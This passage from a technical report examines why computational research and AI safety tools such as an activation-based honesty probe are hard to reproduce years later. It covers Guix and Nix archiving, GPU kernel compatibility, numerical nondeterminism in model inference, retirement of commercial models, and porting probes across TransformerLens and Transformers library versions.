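With Guix, the group would need only two short text files to describe the whole environment, according to *Reproducing software environments* (2021). One lists the packages that the probe uses. The other records the exact revision of Guix, and therefore of all the package definitions that came with it. The reviewer can then use two commands, the first of which the group runs in 2023:

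```
guix describe -f channels > channels.scm
guix time-machine -C channels.scm -- shell -m manifest.scm
```

The second command makes the current version of Guix fetch the 2023 version, which then installs the packages as it would have then. The reviewer can also edit the package list to try a different library, which is hard to do with a container image. Nix and Guix can also produce container images, so the group could keep both a ready-made image and full instructions for building it.

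However, Guix could not describe everything the probe needs. In *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment*, Courtès, Sample and colleagues (2024) limit their promises to free and open-source software, and many of the libraries that run neural networks on GPUs are proprietary.

### When the source code has moved

Software can be rebuilt from source only if its source code is still available. Courtès and colleagues tried to download the source code of every package in five past releases of Guix from its original address. About a year after a release, 3.6 percent of the sources were missing or altered, and after nearly five years, 8.5 percent were. These figures understate the effect on builds, because one missing source can stop many packages from building. The source of one version of OpenJDK, which runs Java programs, was no longer at its original address, and 184 other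 packages depended on it.

Guix therefore falls back on Software Heritage. Since every definition contains the hash of the source, Guix can accept a copy from anywhere, provided that the hash matches. For scikit-learn, a Python library that could train the probe, it would work like this:

1. Guix tries the address in the definition, which is a project page on GitHub.
2. If it gets no answer, it asks Software Heritage for a directory with the right hash. This became possible in January 2024. Until then, the two projects calculated the hashes of directories in different ways.
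3. If Software Heritage hasn't yet calculated that hash for an older copy, Guix looks up the project's address and the label "1.3.2" instead. Developers can move such labels, so this may find the wrong code.
4. Software Heritage puts the files together, which takes anything from minutes to days.
5. Guix checks the hash and stops if it is wrong.

Many projects publish their source as a tarball, a single file that contains all the others. Software Heritage unpacks tarballs and keeps only the contents. Packing them again normally gives a different hash, because the dates or the order of the files have changed. The developers wrote Disarchive, which records how each tarball was put together so that Guix can make an identical one. For the text-processing program sed, which has 987 files, this record is 14 kilobytes after compression. Disarchive could handle 97.3 percent of the 41,521 compressed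 tarballs in the study.

By January 2024, Software Heritage had archived about 94 percent of the sources for that month's Guix packages, but only 72 percent of the sources for the May 2019 packages. Guix cannot always retrieve a source that is in the archive. A reviewer who goes back to the 2019 version of Guix also gets its old recovery code, which could retrieve little from Software Heritage. The developers have begun to move the recovery code into a part of Guix that stays up to date.

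### Why 99.8 percent and 72 percent are not comparable

The best figures for any of these methods come from Nix. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) carried out 709,816 builds in 2024 from 17 revisions of the Nix package collection dated between July 2017 and April 2023. Depending on the revision, between 99.68 and 99.95 percent of the builds succeeded.

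The researchers also compared the results with the original builds, which the Nix project had kept. Between 69 and 91 percent were bitwise identical, and later revisions generally did better. The exception was June 2020, when an update to pip, the standard installer for Python libraries, changed how it compiled files. The share of matching Python packages fell to 6 percent but was above 98 percent by April 2023.

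The 99.8 percent figure for Nix and the 72 percent figure for Docker come from studies that tested different things, so comparing them does not establish that Nix is far better, although it may well be.

| | Docker study | Nix study |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one build | A whole image, often with many packages | One package |
| Where the dependencies came from | Mostly the internet as it was at the time of the test | The Nix project's own store of past builds |
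| Who wrote the instructions | Developers of all kinds of GitHub projects | Contributors to a shared collection with automatic tests |
| Age of the originals | Under two years | Roughly one to seven years |

The most important result is in the second row. For each package, the researchers downloaded the source and finished dependencies from the store and repeated only the last build step. An earlier test had used the same method to rebuild 14,452 of 14,461 packages from 2017. *Rebuildling software years later* (Malka, 2024) confirmed that the earlier test also relied on the store and agreed that rebuilding without it would be harder. The Docker builds had no such store and failed whenever something they needed had changed or disappeared.

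The first row also favours Nix. Suppose that an image needs 200 packages and that each has a 99.8 percent chance of building, independently of the others. All 200 would build only 67 percent of the time (0.998 to the power of 200). Real failures aren't independent, but the example shows how much higher a rate per package can be than a rate per environment. The last row favours Docker, because the Nix packages were mostly much older than the Docker images and still built.

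Guix's *Adventures on the quest for long-term reproducible deployment* describes an attempt to rebuild software from 2019 for which no prebuilt packages were available. Several builds failed because of the current date. OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections, failed because its tests use security certificates that had expired. OpenJDK would not build because its currency data was more than ten years old. Python 3.9 to 3.11 would not build on a recent type of Intel processor. Only a handful of packages had such problems, but much other software depends on them.

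The developers solved this with a virtual machine that imitates an older processor and has its clock set to January 2020. One version of OpenSSL then failed because its certificates were not valid yet, so it needed the clock set to about May 2020. With the right date, the old packages built again, and the project now offers finished copies of some of them. But storing finished packages costs money. One of Guix's two build services keeps them for only about two years, and the Nix project has considered deleting part of its 20-year history. Guix's developers aim to make it possible to go back years, and they leave going back decades to archivists.

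### The Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge

All these tests check whether software can be built or installed. There is much less evidence on whether old research code still gives its published result.

Hinsen and Nicolas Rougier founded ReScience C, a journal for replications of computational research, in 2015. Its *Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge* invited researchers to find the code behind an article they had published before 2010 and run it on a current machine with as few changes as possible. They could enter only their own code. There was no prize, and the organisers welcomed reports of failure and expected most reports to be failures.

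By late August 2020, 35 researchers had proposed 43 articles and written 28 reports. The journal had accepted 13 of the reports, 11 of which described a success. The special issue's twentieth article appeared in 2023, according to ReScience C's list of contents. Malka and colleagues say that participants generally succeeded but had significant difficulties.

The success rate of 11 out of 13, or 85 percent, can't be generalized to all ten-year-old research code. The entrants were volunteers with an interest in the subject, and people who knew that their code was lost or hopeless had little reason to apply. The entrants also knew their own programs, could remember or guess what an undocumented file was for, and were willing to spend time on repairs. Of the 43 articles they first proposed, only 11 had led to a published success by that date, although many reports were still under review. Writing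 in *ReScience*, Hinsen and Rougier (2021) acknowledge a similar problem in the journal as a whole, giving its replication rate as 100 percent and adding the words "strong bias".

Outsiders have much less success running research code. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2021) reports that 25 percent of published research code ran without any cleaning, close to the 27 percent that the same team had found earlier for Python code. Collberg and colleagues, whose 2014 results Hinsen and Rougier quote, looked at 402 computer-science papers that relied on code. They could get and build the code within 30 minutes for 32 percent of the papers, and with more effort for 48 percent. Part of the gap between outsiders and the volunteers is due to effort, because the volunteers were free to repair their code, while the 2021 study counted only code that ran as it was.

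The challenge did not test containers as a way to preserve code, because Docker did not exist when these articles came out. It showed that some code can last ten years without a container when its author is available to help. The reviewer of the probe cannot count on that help, because the person who wrote the scripts in 2023 may have left research.

One of the entries used Guix to rerun a study of backups for mobile devices, and was meant to demonstrate how to make an environment that lasts. A few years later, Guix's developers found that the environment could no longer be installed from source because of the expired dates described above. Restoring it required the virtual machine with the old clock.

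### Seven search engines, four years later

Lin and Zhang (2020), in *Reproducibility is a Process, not an Achievement*, ran other people's code as well as their own. In 2015, Lin and others organised a project in which the developers of seven search engines each supplied a script. Each script was supposed to install the engine, index a large collection of web pages and calculate how well the engine answered a set of test queries, all with a single command. Four years later, Lin and Zhang ran the scripts on two servers, one bought in 2017 and one in 2019, each with the operating system of its time.

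| Search engine | 2017 server | 2019 server | Reason for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | Same scores | Same scores | |
| ATIRE | Same scores | Failed | The newer compiler rejected the code |
| JASS | Almost the same scores | Failed | It depends on ATIRE |
| Lucene | Almost the same scores | Failed | It relied on an undocumented feature that newer Java lacks |
| Indri | Different scores | Failed | It crashed as it began to build its index |
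| Galago | Failed | Failed | An error after indexing, in a little-used component |
| MG4J | Failed | Failed | The download had disappeared |

Five of the seven systems worked on the older server, but only one, Terrier, worked on the newer server. Lin and Zhang got ATIRE and Lucene running on the newer server after some debugging, but still count them as failures because the project had promised scripts that would work without debugging. Terrier's script left out two of the four methods reported in 2015.

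Indri's case should worry the probe's reviewer most, because its script finished without an error on the older server, and only a comparison with the old scores showed that anything was wrong. Lin and Zhang call the changes in its scores slight, but they reversed the order of Indri's two search methods on the first set of queries. The simpler method rose from 0.2597 in 2015 to 0.2746 in the new run, while the other went from 0.2621 to 0.2624. Lin and Zhang do not explain the change.

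Stored images would probably have prevented the failures of ATIRE, JASS and Lucene, because the compiler and Java would have stayed at their 2015 versions. They would also have helped with MG4J if they already contained the engine. A Dockerfile that downloaded MG4J from the same address would have failed just as the script did.

Lin and Zhang recommend Docker for this reason, and the 2019 edition of the project used it. They suggest keeping the images somewhere stable, such as Docker Hub, the best-known registry. That choice seems optimistic given the 2,079 images that Malka and colleagues could not find. Zenodo, which Lin and Zhang recommend for downloads, would be a better place for the images too. Lin and Zhang also expect something else to replace Docker one day. A reviewer would then need an old copy of Docker, or a newer program that still reads its images.

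## Why can an intact snapshot fail when hardware or models change?

The probe's container image does not include the physical GPU or the host machine's driver that the group used in 2023. Even if the reviewer has the image and a program that can run it, the old code may not start on a newer GPU, or it may run and give slightly different numbers. In studies of commercial models, the image also lacks the model, which the company keeps on its servers and can withdraw.

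### Which code runs on which GPU

Programs use a GPU through its driver. NVIDIA's developer guide, *The CUDA platform*, says the driver belongs on the host's operating system and is a separate product from the CUDA toolkit, which provides libraries and tools for GPU programs. The probe's image contains the toolkit libraries it needs and PyTorch, its general neural network library. When the reviewer starts the container, these 2023 libraries must work with whatever driver and GPU the host has in 2026.

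NVIDIA gives every GPU a compute capability, a number such as 8.6, where 8 is the major version and 6 the minor version. PyTorch's developers compile the library's GPU functions, called kernels, before release. They can supply each kernel as a cubin, which is machine code for one compute capability. They can also supply it as PTX, an intermediate code that the driver can compile later, even for a GPU that did not exist at release.

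NVIDIA's *Blackwell Compatibility Guide* (2026) describes what happens when a program starts a kernel:

1. The CUDA runtime, one of the toolkit's libraries, reads the GPU's compute capability.
2. It looks for a cubin with the same major version and the same or a lower minor version. If there is one, the GPU runs it.
3. If there is none, it looks for PTX made for the same or a lower compute capability, which the driver then compiles for this GPU.
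4. If it finds neither, the kernel does not start and the program gets an error.

| Code in the library | GPU's compute capability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cubin for 8.6 | 8.9 | Runs |
| Cubin for 8.6 | 8.0 | Fails, because the GPU's minor version is lower |
| Cubin for 8.6 | 9.0 | Fails, because the major version is different |
| PTX for 8.0 | 12.0 | Runs after the driver has compiled it |

PTX has an exception. Developers can write it to use special features of one generation, and then it works only on that generation.

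Suppose the probe's image contains PyTorch 2.0.1 for CUDA 11.8, and the reviewer has a GeForce RTX 5060 Ti, a Blackwell card with compute capability 12.0. In *Pytorch support for sm120*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user tried that combination and then PyTorch 2.1 with CUDA 12.1. Both attempts failed with the error "no kernel image is available for execution on the device". Here, "image" means compiled GPU code, not a container image. By NVIDIA's rule, these versions of PyTorch contained neither a cubin for a 12.x GPU nor PTX that the driver could use instead. The user already had a recent driver, so updating it would not have helped.

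The advice in the thread was to install a version of PyTorch built with CUDA 12.8 or later, which means PyTorch 2.7 or later. This gets the GPU working, but the reviewer would then run the probe on a different version of PyTorch from the one that gave 91 percent. Upgrading PyTorch can also force other upgrades. Another user in the thread had a Blackwell card and company code that needed Python 3.8, which PyTorch had stopped supporting before it supported Blackwell. The probe uses Python 3.10, so it avoids that conflict.

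The reviewer should first try to rent an older GPU of the type listed in the group's hardware notes, because the image can run on it unchanged. If that isn't possible, the reviewer can still recompute the 91 percent on a laptop from any activations the group saved.

The group could have discovered the problem in 2023 by using NVIDIA's `CUDA_FORCE_PTX_JIT=1` setting, which makes a program ignore its cubins and compile everything from PTX. A program that works with this setting should also work on later GPU generations, while one that fails is limited to the generations its developers compiled for. Even if the program runs from PTX, its results may still differ in the last digits because the 2026 driver's compiler generates the machine code.

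Newer software can also drop older GPUs. In March 2026, a user of Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science code, reported in *Pytorch CUDA P100 GPU Incompatibility* (2026) that training no longer worked on a Tesla P100, which has compute capability 6.0. The user said the code had worked a few weeks earlier and suspected a change to Kaggle's Docker environment. The installed PyTorch had cubins only for 7.0, 7.5, 8.0, 8.6, 9.0, 10.0 and 12.0, and the error was the same "no kernel image" message. PTX could not have helped, because the driver cannot compile it for GPUs older than its target.

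An image from before the change would presumably have kept the P100 working. So a laboratory with both old and new GPUs may need two environments for the same tool, and the two may give different results.

### Why the same code and weights can give different outputs

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. In this format, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078125, so the total rounds up. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when it then adds 0.0027. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

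A language model performs many such additions. In the probe's model, a typical activation is the sum of thousands of products. The software divides these sums among the GPU's cores in a way that is fast for that type of GPU and for the batch size, the number of texts processed together. A different GPU or batch size can therefore change the order of addition.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, shows how large this effect can be. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, and had it write 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) each time. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, to 0, so that the model always took the most likely one.

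The 1,000 outputs included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Thinking Machines Lab found that such differences in a language model's text arise because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other requests arrive at that moment. When the researchers replaced the kernels with ones that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts they generated were identical. They also found that the cause was not GPU cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as many people had thought. On one GPU, the same matrix multiplication gave the same bits in all 1,000 repetitions.

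Using the new kernels made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the kernels. The method also does not guarantee the same output on another type of GPU or with another version of PyTorch.

Fixing the random seed does not remove these differences either. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of tokens, while the differences come from the arithmetic. The probe's developers should therefore record the batch size along with the GPU type.

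Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores by running each model at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's score across the set-ups, in percentage points. Only the first model works through a problem at length before it answers.

| Model and test | bfloat16 | 32-bit |
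|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9-point figure is an extreme case. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points, and the model writes thousands of tokens per problem. One changed token near the start can lead to a different chain of reasoning. Where two of the texts diverged, the model had given the top two candidate tokens probabilities of 46.65 and 46.64 percent, close enough for a rounding difference to reverse their order.

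The probe should be much more stable if the group saved the test answers as text. The language model then only reads each answer, and a small rounding difference in the activations produces a small difference in *p*. But if the scripts make the model generate its answers again, the reviewer may be scoring 2,000 partly different texts, and the old labels may no longer be correct for them.

Inputs can change too, even when every file stays the same. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 percent of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs for this reason alone. They solved this by holding the date constant, and similar details are worth checking for when storing a snapshot.

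Cooper and colleagues also offer the best evidence so far that different GPUs can produce the same bits. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every GPU. They tested seven matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100, which have three different hardware designs, and each gave bitwise identical results on all three. With NVIDIA's standard library, none of the seven matched on all three GPUs, even in 32-bit arithmetic, although the differences were tiny.

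Their method covers the matrix multiplications in a model's linear layers, which account for most of the arithmetic, but not the other operations. They did not test it on Blackwell. It is useful for new work but can't reproduce the exact results of the probe's 2023 run, because that run added numbers in a different order.

### What can "exact" mean?

The group can promise three levels of agreement, and it should choose one before anyone tries to re-run the probe.

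| Standard | What the reviewer checks for the probe | When it is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Every value of *p* matches the reference output in every bit | Same type of GPU, driver, libraries and batch size |
| Identical score | The probe again sorts 1,820 of the 2,000 answers correctly | Similar hardware and few borderline answers |
| Score within a tolerance | For example, between 1,810 and 1,830 correct, with no *p* off by more than 0.01 | Another generation of GPU, or newer libraries |

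Identical bits are the easiest to check, because the reviewer only has to compare two hashes. But a mismatch does not show whether the difference matters. An identical score can hide errors that cancel out, which is why the last row also limits the change in each *p*.

A tolerance needs to be specified as absolute or relative. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked language models to list the parts of a prompt and checked how many repetitions the number of parts took to settle. Sarkar had described the tolerance as relative to the average, but the code used an absolute value of 0.05 parts. Of 98 cases, 50 settled before the last run under the absolute tolerance, and 80 did under a relative tolerance of 5 percent. The probe has the same ambiguity. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 would let a *p* of 0.004 rise to 0.014, more than three times as high, while a relative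 tolerance of 1 percent would allow almost no change.

The group can set a sensible tolerance by running the probe in 2023 on two or three types of GPU and several batch sizes, and recording how much the results vary. It should not use the ordinary statistical margin of error, because that describes how much the score would vary with new questions, and the reviewer is using the same ones. With 2,000 answers and a score of 91 percent, the standard error is about 0.6 points, but a drop of a full point on the same questions would still need an explanation.

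Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who reports a single run at temperature 0. Otherwise, they suggest doing several runs at a higher temperature and reporting the average with error bars. For long generated texts, this is more honest than reporting one score, which nobody can expect to reproduce exactly.

### What happens when a company withdraws a model

Researchers use most commercial models through an API, which lets their scripts send requests to the company's servers. Suppose the probe paper also includes a comparison with Anthropic's Claude 2.0. The group used it to classify the 2,000 test answers as true or false, and it classified 84 percent correctly. The group's snapshot can include the prompts, the model's name and its responses, but not the model itself. Anthropic retired Claude 2.0 in July 2025, so when the reviewer runs the script in late 2026, every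 request fails.

The three largest American providers all retire models. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, with an exception for safety and legal compliance. Google offers its Gemini models through the Gemini API for developers and Google Cloud for businesses. It announces changes to the Gemini API in a running log, while Google Cloud sets a model's retirement date after the next stable version comes out.

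| Service | Notice | What happens to an old script |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | It gets an error |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months, 3 months for specialised versions, as little as 2 weeks for previews | The standard API rejects its requests; some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity |
| Google Cloud | New users lose access one month before retirement | It usually gets an error |
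| Gemini API | Varied in 2026; the log gave none for Gemini 3.7 Flash and more than three months for Gemini 2.0 | It gets an error, or a newer model answers |

These periods are short compared with the life of a paper. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after releasing it. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, half the notice its policy promises for generally available models. Versions that customers, including research groups, have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data) disappear along with the original model.

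The last possibility in the table is worse for a reviewer than an error, because an old script would finish normally and report a score for a different model. Lin and Zhang found a similar silent failure with Indri. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and replaced it eight weeks later, and the Gemini API has since sent requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced on 1 December that it would also redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which it had released as its most capable model seven weeks earlier.

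A model can also be available to its existing users but not to a reviewer. To save capacity, Google limited Gemini 2.5 in September 2026 to people who had used it before.

Model APIs can also drop settings. Many papers report using temperature 0, but the newest version of Anthropic's API, from October 2026, rejects any request that sets a temperature. Older versions still accept the setting for older models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, custom temperatures on Gemini 3.6 Flash "will be ignored if set", so a script can request temperature 0 and run at another value without warning.

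### How much published research this affects

In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing published between 2018 and June 2026. They used a language model to extract the name of every model each paper used, and a manual check of 100 papers found the extraction 94.6 percent accurate. They then looked up the retirement dates of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

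Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from one of these companies, 71.6 percent used at least one that its provider had marked for retirement, and 34.3 percent used at least one that no longer ran. The first figure includes models that still worked, since a model usually runs until its shutdown date. A paper does not necessarily fail when one of its models is gone, but 1,348 papers had lost every closed model they used from these companies. Only 14 percent of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version, so even before a shutdown, a reader often cannot tell which version to request.

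The problem may be just as serious in medicine. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42 percent of cases, the model had already retired by publication or was due to retire within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days, and 256 mentions were in papers published after the model had retired.

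The 42 percent is now too low. Since Wolfrath and colleagues did their count, OpenAI has set a retirement date for GPT-4o, which accounted for another 15 percent of the mentions. However, the study doesn't show how many readers ever try to re-run such papers.

### Keeping the weights is different from giving access

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything other AI laboratories had done, but that the problem of practical access to old models remained unsolved. The retirement policies of OpenAI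 and Google Cloud don't promise to keep model weights, though both companies may keep them anyway.

The promise does not help the reviewer today, because nobody outside Anthropic can query Claude 2.0, even though the company still has the weights. Anthropic explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number, while storing the weights costs little. In Chue Hong and colleagues' terms, the model is in hibernation, and somebody would have to revive it. Reviving it after ten years would probably involve the same GPU and driver problems as running the probe's image.

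Anthropic has gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service. Researchers can also apply to use it through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company intends to approve requests liberally, but does not promise the same for other models. This arrangement comes closest to what a reviewer needs, although it depends on Anthropic's continued goodwill.

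A commercial service can also withdraw a model whose weights remain public. Sarkar tested eight open models through one such service between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and by 17 August it had withdrawn four of them. Unlike Claude 2.0, such models can still be downloaded and run by anyone with enough computing power. But a local copy may run with different software or numerical precision, and Sarkar could not verify exactly which weights the service had used. Researchers who use an open model through somebody else's API should therefore save its weights, or at least their hashes, if they want the study to last.

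### What saved transcripts can and cannot replace

In an API study, the model's responses are the part researchers can always keep, unless the provider's terms forbid it. For the comparison with Claude 2.0, the group should save the full text of all 2,000 responses, along with the prompts, settings, date and exact model version. The reviewer could then answer only some questions about the 84 percent figure.

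| Question | Do the saved responses answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the group add up the score correctly? | Yes |
| Did the script misread responses such as "probably false"? | Yes, if the group saved the full text |
| Would stricter marking change the score? | Yes |
| Would the model give the same responses again? | Only roughly, and only if the group saved several per question |
| Would a better prompt have raised the score? | No |
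| Does the result hold for new questions? | No |
| What did the model's activations look like? | No |

The fourth row matters because a single response is only one of those the model might have given. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, a researcher who saved one text about Feynman could not have told from it that the model could produce 79 others.

Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, which made it possible to re-examine the study without new responses after half the models had become unavailable. The audit uncovered the confusion about the tolerance. It also showed that a different but no less reasonable rule for combining repeated measurements changed the results for four of the eight models and shifted the main figure by 7 percentage points.

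But the saved files could not show why one DeepSeek model had returned nothing in 27 attempts. An early version of the study called DeepSeek's models inaccessible. Sarkar later suspected that the testing program had stopped waiting after 60 seconds. By then, the service had retired the model, so nobody could test this explanation, and Sarkar withdrew the claim that the models were inaccessible.

Dong and colleagues want authors to state in each paper what will remain possible after a model is retired. Authors could release the raw outputs, name an open model as a substitute and report its score, or admit that exact replication will be impossible. The probe's developers could do the first two by saving Claude 2.0's responses and giving the same 2,000 answers to an open model. If the open model scored 79 percent, the reviewer could re-run that test in full. The score would provide a baseline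 that people can still test with new prompts and questions, though it would not confirm Claude 2.0's 84 percent.

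## What does it take to keep a safety tool working on new models?

The trained parameters in the 2023 snapshot fit only the old model, so the safety team has to port the tool to its 2026 model and then keep it working as libraries change and newer models come out.

### Porting the probe step by step

Suppose the old model has 32 layers and the probe reads the activations after the 16th. The new model has 64 layers and produces 8,192 activations per token instead of 4,096. Porting the probe to the new model takes six steps.

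1. Map the new model's internal parts. The team reads the model's code to learn the name of each part and how the numbers pass from one layer to the next. The 16th layer was halfway through the old model, so the team starts with the 32nd layer of the new one and plans to try its neighbours.
2. Adapt the code. The scripts need the new names, a new way to load the model, and the new model's template for questions and answers.
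3. Compare activations with a reference implementation, which is code that other people already trust to run the model correctly. The team feeds the same text to both and checks that the numbers agree at every layer.
4. Retrain the probe. The new model writes a fresh set of honest and false answers, the team labels them, and the script fits 8,192 values for *w* and one for *b*.
5. Test the probe on answers that the team left out of the training, and save *p* for each one.
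6. Release the port with a version number, a list of the models it works on and a snapshot of its own.

Only steps 4 and 5 concern false answers. Every tool that reads activations needs the first three, so it makes sense for one library to do them for everybody. TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of language models, does this with adapters, which are Python classes that each cover one family of models with the same design. According to TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide*, an adapter contains settings such as the type of normalisation, a map from the library's standard names to the model's own, and rules for rearranging the weights. TransformerLens now supports more than 9,000 models from over 50 families. Before it had adapters, developers had to reimplement each new design inside the library and verify the copy, according to their funding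 request on Manifund, *TransformerLens bridge funding*.

TransformerLens' *Contributing* calls the work on an adapter "mostly bookkeeping", but it is easy to get wrong. The normalisation step before attention is called `input_layernorm` in most models of the Llama family but `attention_layernorm` in Apertus, a similar model. Layer numbering also varies. Hugging Face's list of activations starts with the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, so item 16 is the output of the 16th layer. TransformerLens numbers its blocks from zero, so block 16 is the 17th layer. If the probe's developers copied the number 16 from Hugging Face to TransformerLens, they would read activations one layer too high and get no error message.

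Step 3 should catch this. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends starting with a single token and 32-bit arithmetic, then working up from the embeddings to find the first place where the two versions differ. The developers usually see differences below 0.00005 and treat anything from 0.0001 upwards as suspicious. In bfloat16, differences of up to 0.01 can come from rounding.

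A small difference can come from a bug as well as from rounding. To tell which, the developers repeat the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits instead of 7. This shrinks a rounding difference by about eight orders of magnitude but does not change the size of a bug's effect.

The right tolerance also depends on the model's design. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called "experts". A tiny rounding difference can change which experts handle a token, which makes the results differ much more. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the errors in the final outputs of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, have a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision.

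The adapter guide suggests saving memory by testing on the smallest models in a family, preferably those with at most 7 billion parameters. A safety team that works with a much larger model should repeat the tests on that model.

A library update can also invalidate an old probe on the model it was trained on. TransformerLens 3.0 introduced a new interface that leaves the weights as Hugging Face stores them. The older interface rearranges them first, which makes some analyses easier. Apart from rounding, this doesn't change the model's answers, but it can change the activations. A probe trained through the older interface may therefore give wrong values of *p* through the new one, unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. The older interface still works in all 3.x versions, but the developers will remove it in the next major version.

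### What Transformers v5 changed

Suppose the probe's scripts load the language model with Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model designs. Transformers belongs to the third of Hinsen's layers, and TransformerLens also builds on it. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), published with a trial version that December, reports that the library is installed more than 3 million times a day and includes over 400 model designs, up from 40 when version 4 came out five years earlier. The full version 5 followed in January 2026.

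Version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library removed head masking and head pruning, two features that interpretability researchers had used. Attention heads are units within a layer that move information between tokens. Masking let researchers switch off chosen heads while the model ran to see what it did without them, and pruning let them delete heads. The *Transformers v5 release notes* explain that only a few old models supported these features, and advise people who need them to stay with version 4.

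Several other changes would affect a script from 2023:

| Change in version 5 | What happens to an old script |
|---|---|
| No more head masking or pruning | Experiments that use them need version 4 or new code |
| `config.rope_theta`, a setting for how the model encodes word order, has moved | A script that reads it stops with an error |
| Models that handle images and text have lost the shortcut `model.language_model` | A script that reaches the activations this way stops with an error |
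| `load_in_8bit`, an option for loading a compressed model, has gone | A script that uses it needs the newer option |
| Models load in the precision in which their developers saved them, no longer always in 32 bits | The script runs, but the activations may differ slightly |

The last change is the hardest to notice because the scripts still finish normally. If the probe's developers never specified a precision, version 4 loaded the 16-bit weights as 32-bit numbers, whereas version 5 leaves them at 16 bits. As a result, a few borderline answers may end up on the other side of the threshold. Somebody who knows about the change can prevent this by adding one argument to the line that loads the model.

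The reviewer can avoid all these changes by staying with version 4. The safety team often can't, because support for a new model design usually arrives in a new version of the library, and Hugging Face has added one to three models a week for five years. LMMs Engine is a program for training models that handle both images and text. Its *Transformers 5.0 Migration Guide* lists Qwen3.5 as requiring Transformers 5.3.0 or later, and LLaVA-OneVision1.5 and three other models as requiring a version below 5.0. A team that wants to compare Qwen3.5 with one of those four needs two environments.

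Updates have also become more frequent. Hugging Face used to release a minor version about every five weeks and planned to release one every week from version 5 on, so that users would get new models sooner. According to Hugging Face's *Legacy model contribution*, it had reached version 5.15.0 by late August 2026, or about one minor version every two weeks. Minor versions can also break code. Hugging Face's *New Model additions* describes one that renamed the classes for the model Ernie 4.5 VL and removed several ready-made tasks.

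Each change makes work for the projects that build on Transformers. The commit log in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* includes a fix for a setting that version 5 had removed, and changes to tests so that they accept a range of values. The Apertus adapter needed a patch because version 5 creates a model with empty placeholders and fills in the weights later, but one of Apertus's functions reads two of its values before they are there. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* describes a workaround that delays the reading. The developers had to write this code for a fault in another project, and they will have to remember to delete it once Hugging Face fixes the problem.

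### How Inspect Evals checks its evaluations

Evaluations also need maintenance, although they don't need retraining. Inspect is a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for writing and running tests of language models, and Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests for it. AISI created the collection with the non-profit Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. It had more than 70 evaluations in July 2025 and more than 120 by May 2026, covering subjects such as scientific knowledge, hacking and resistance to harmful requests.

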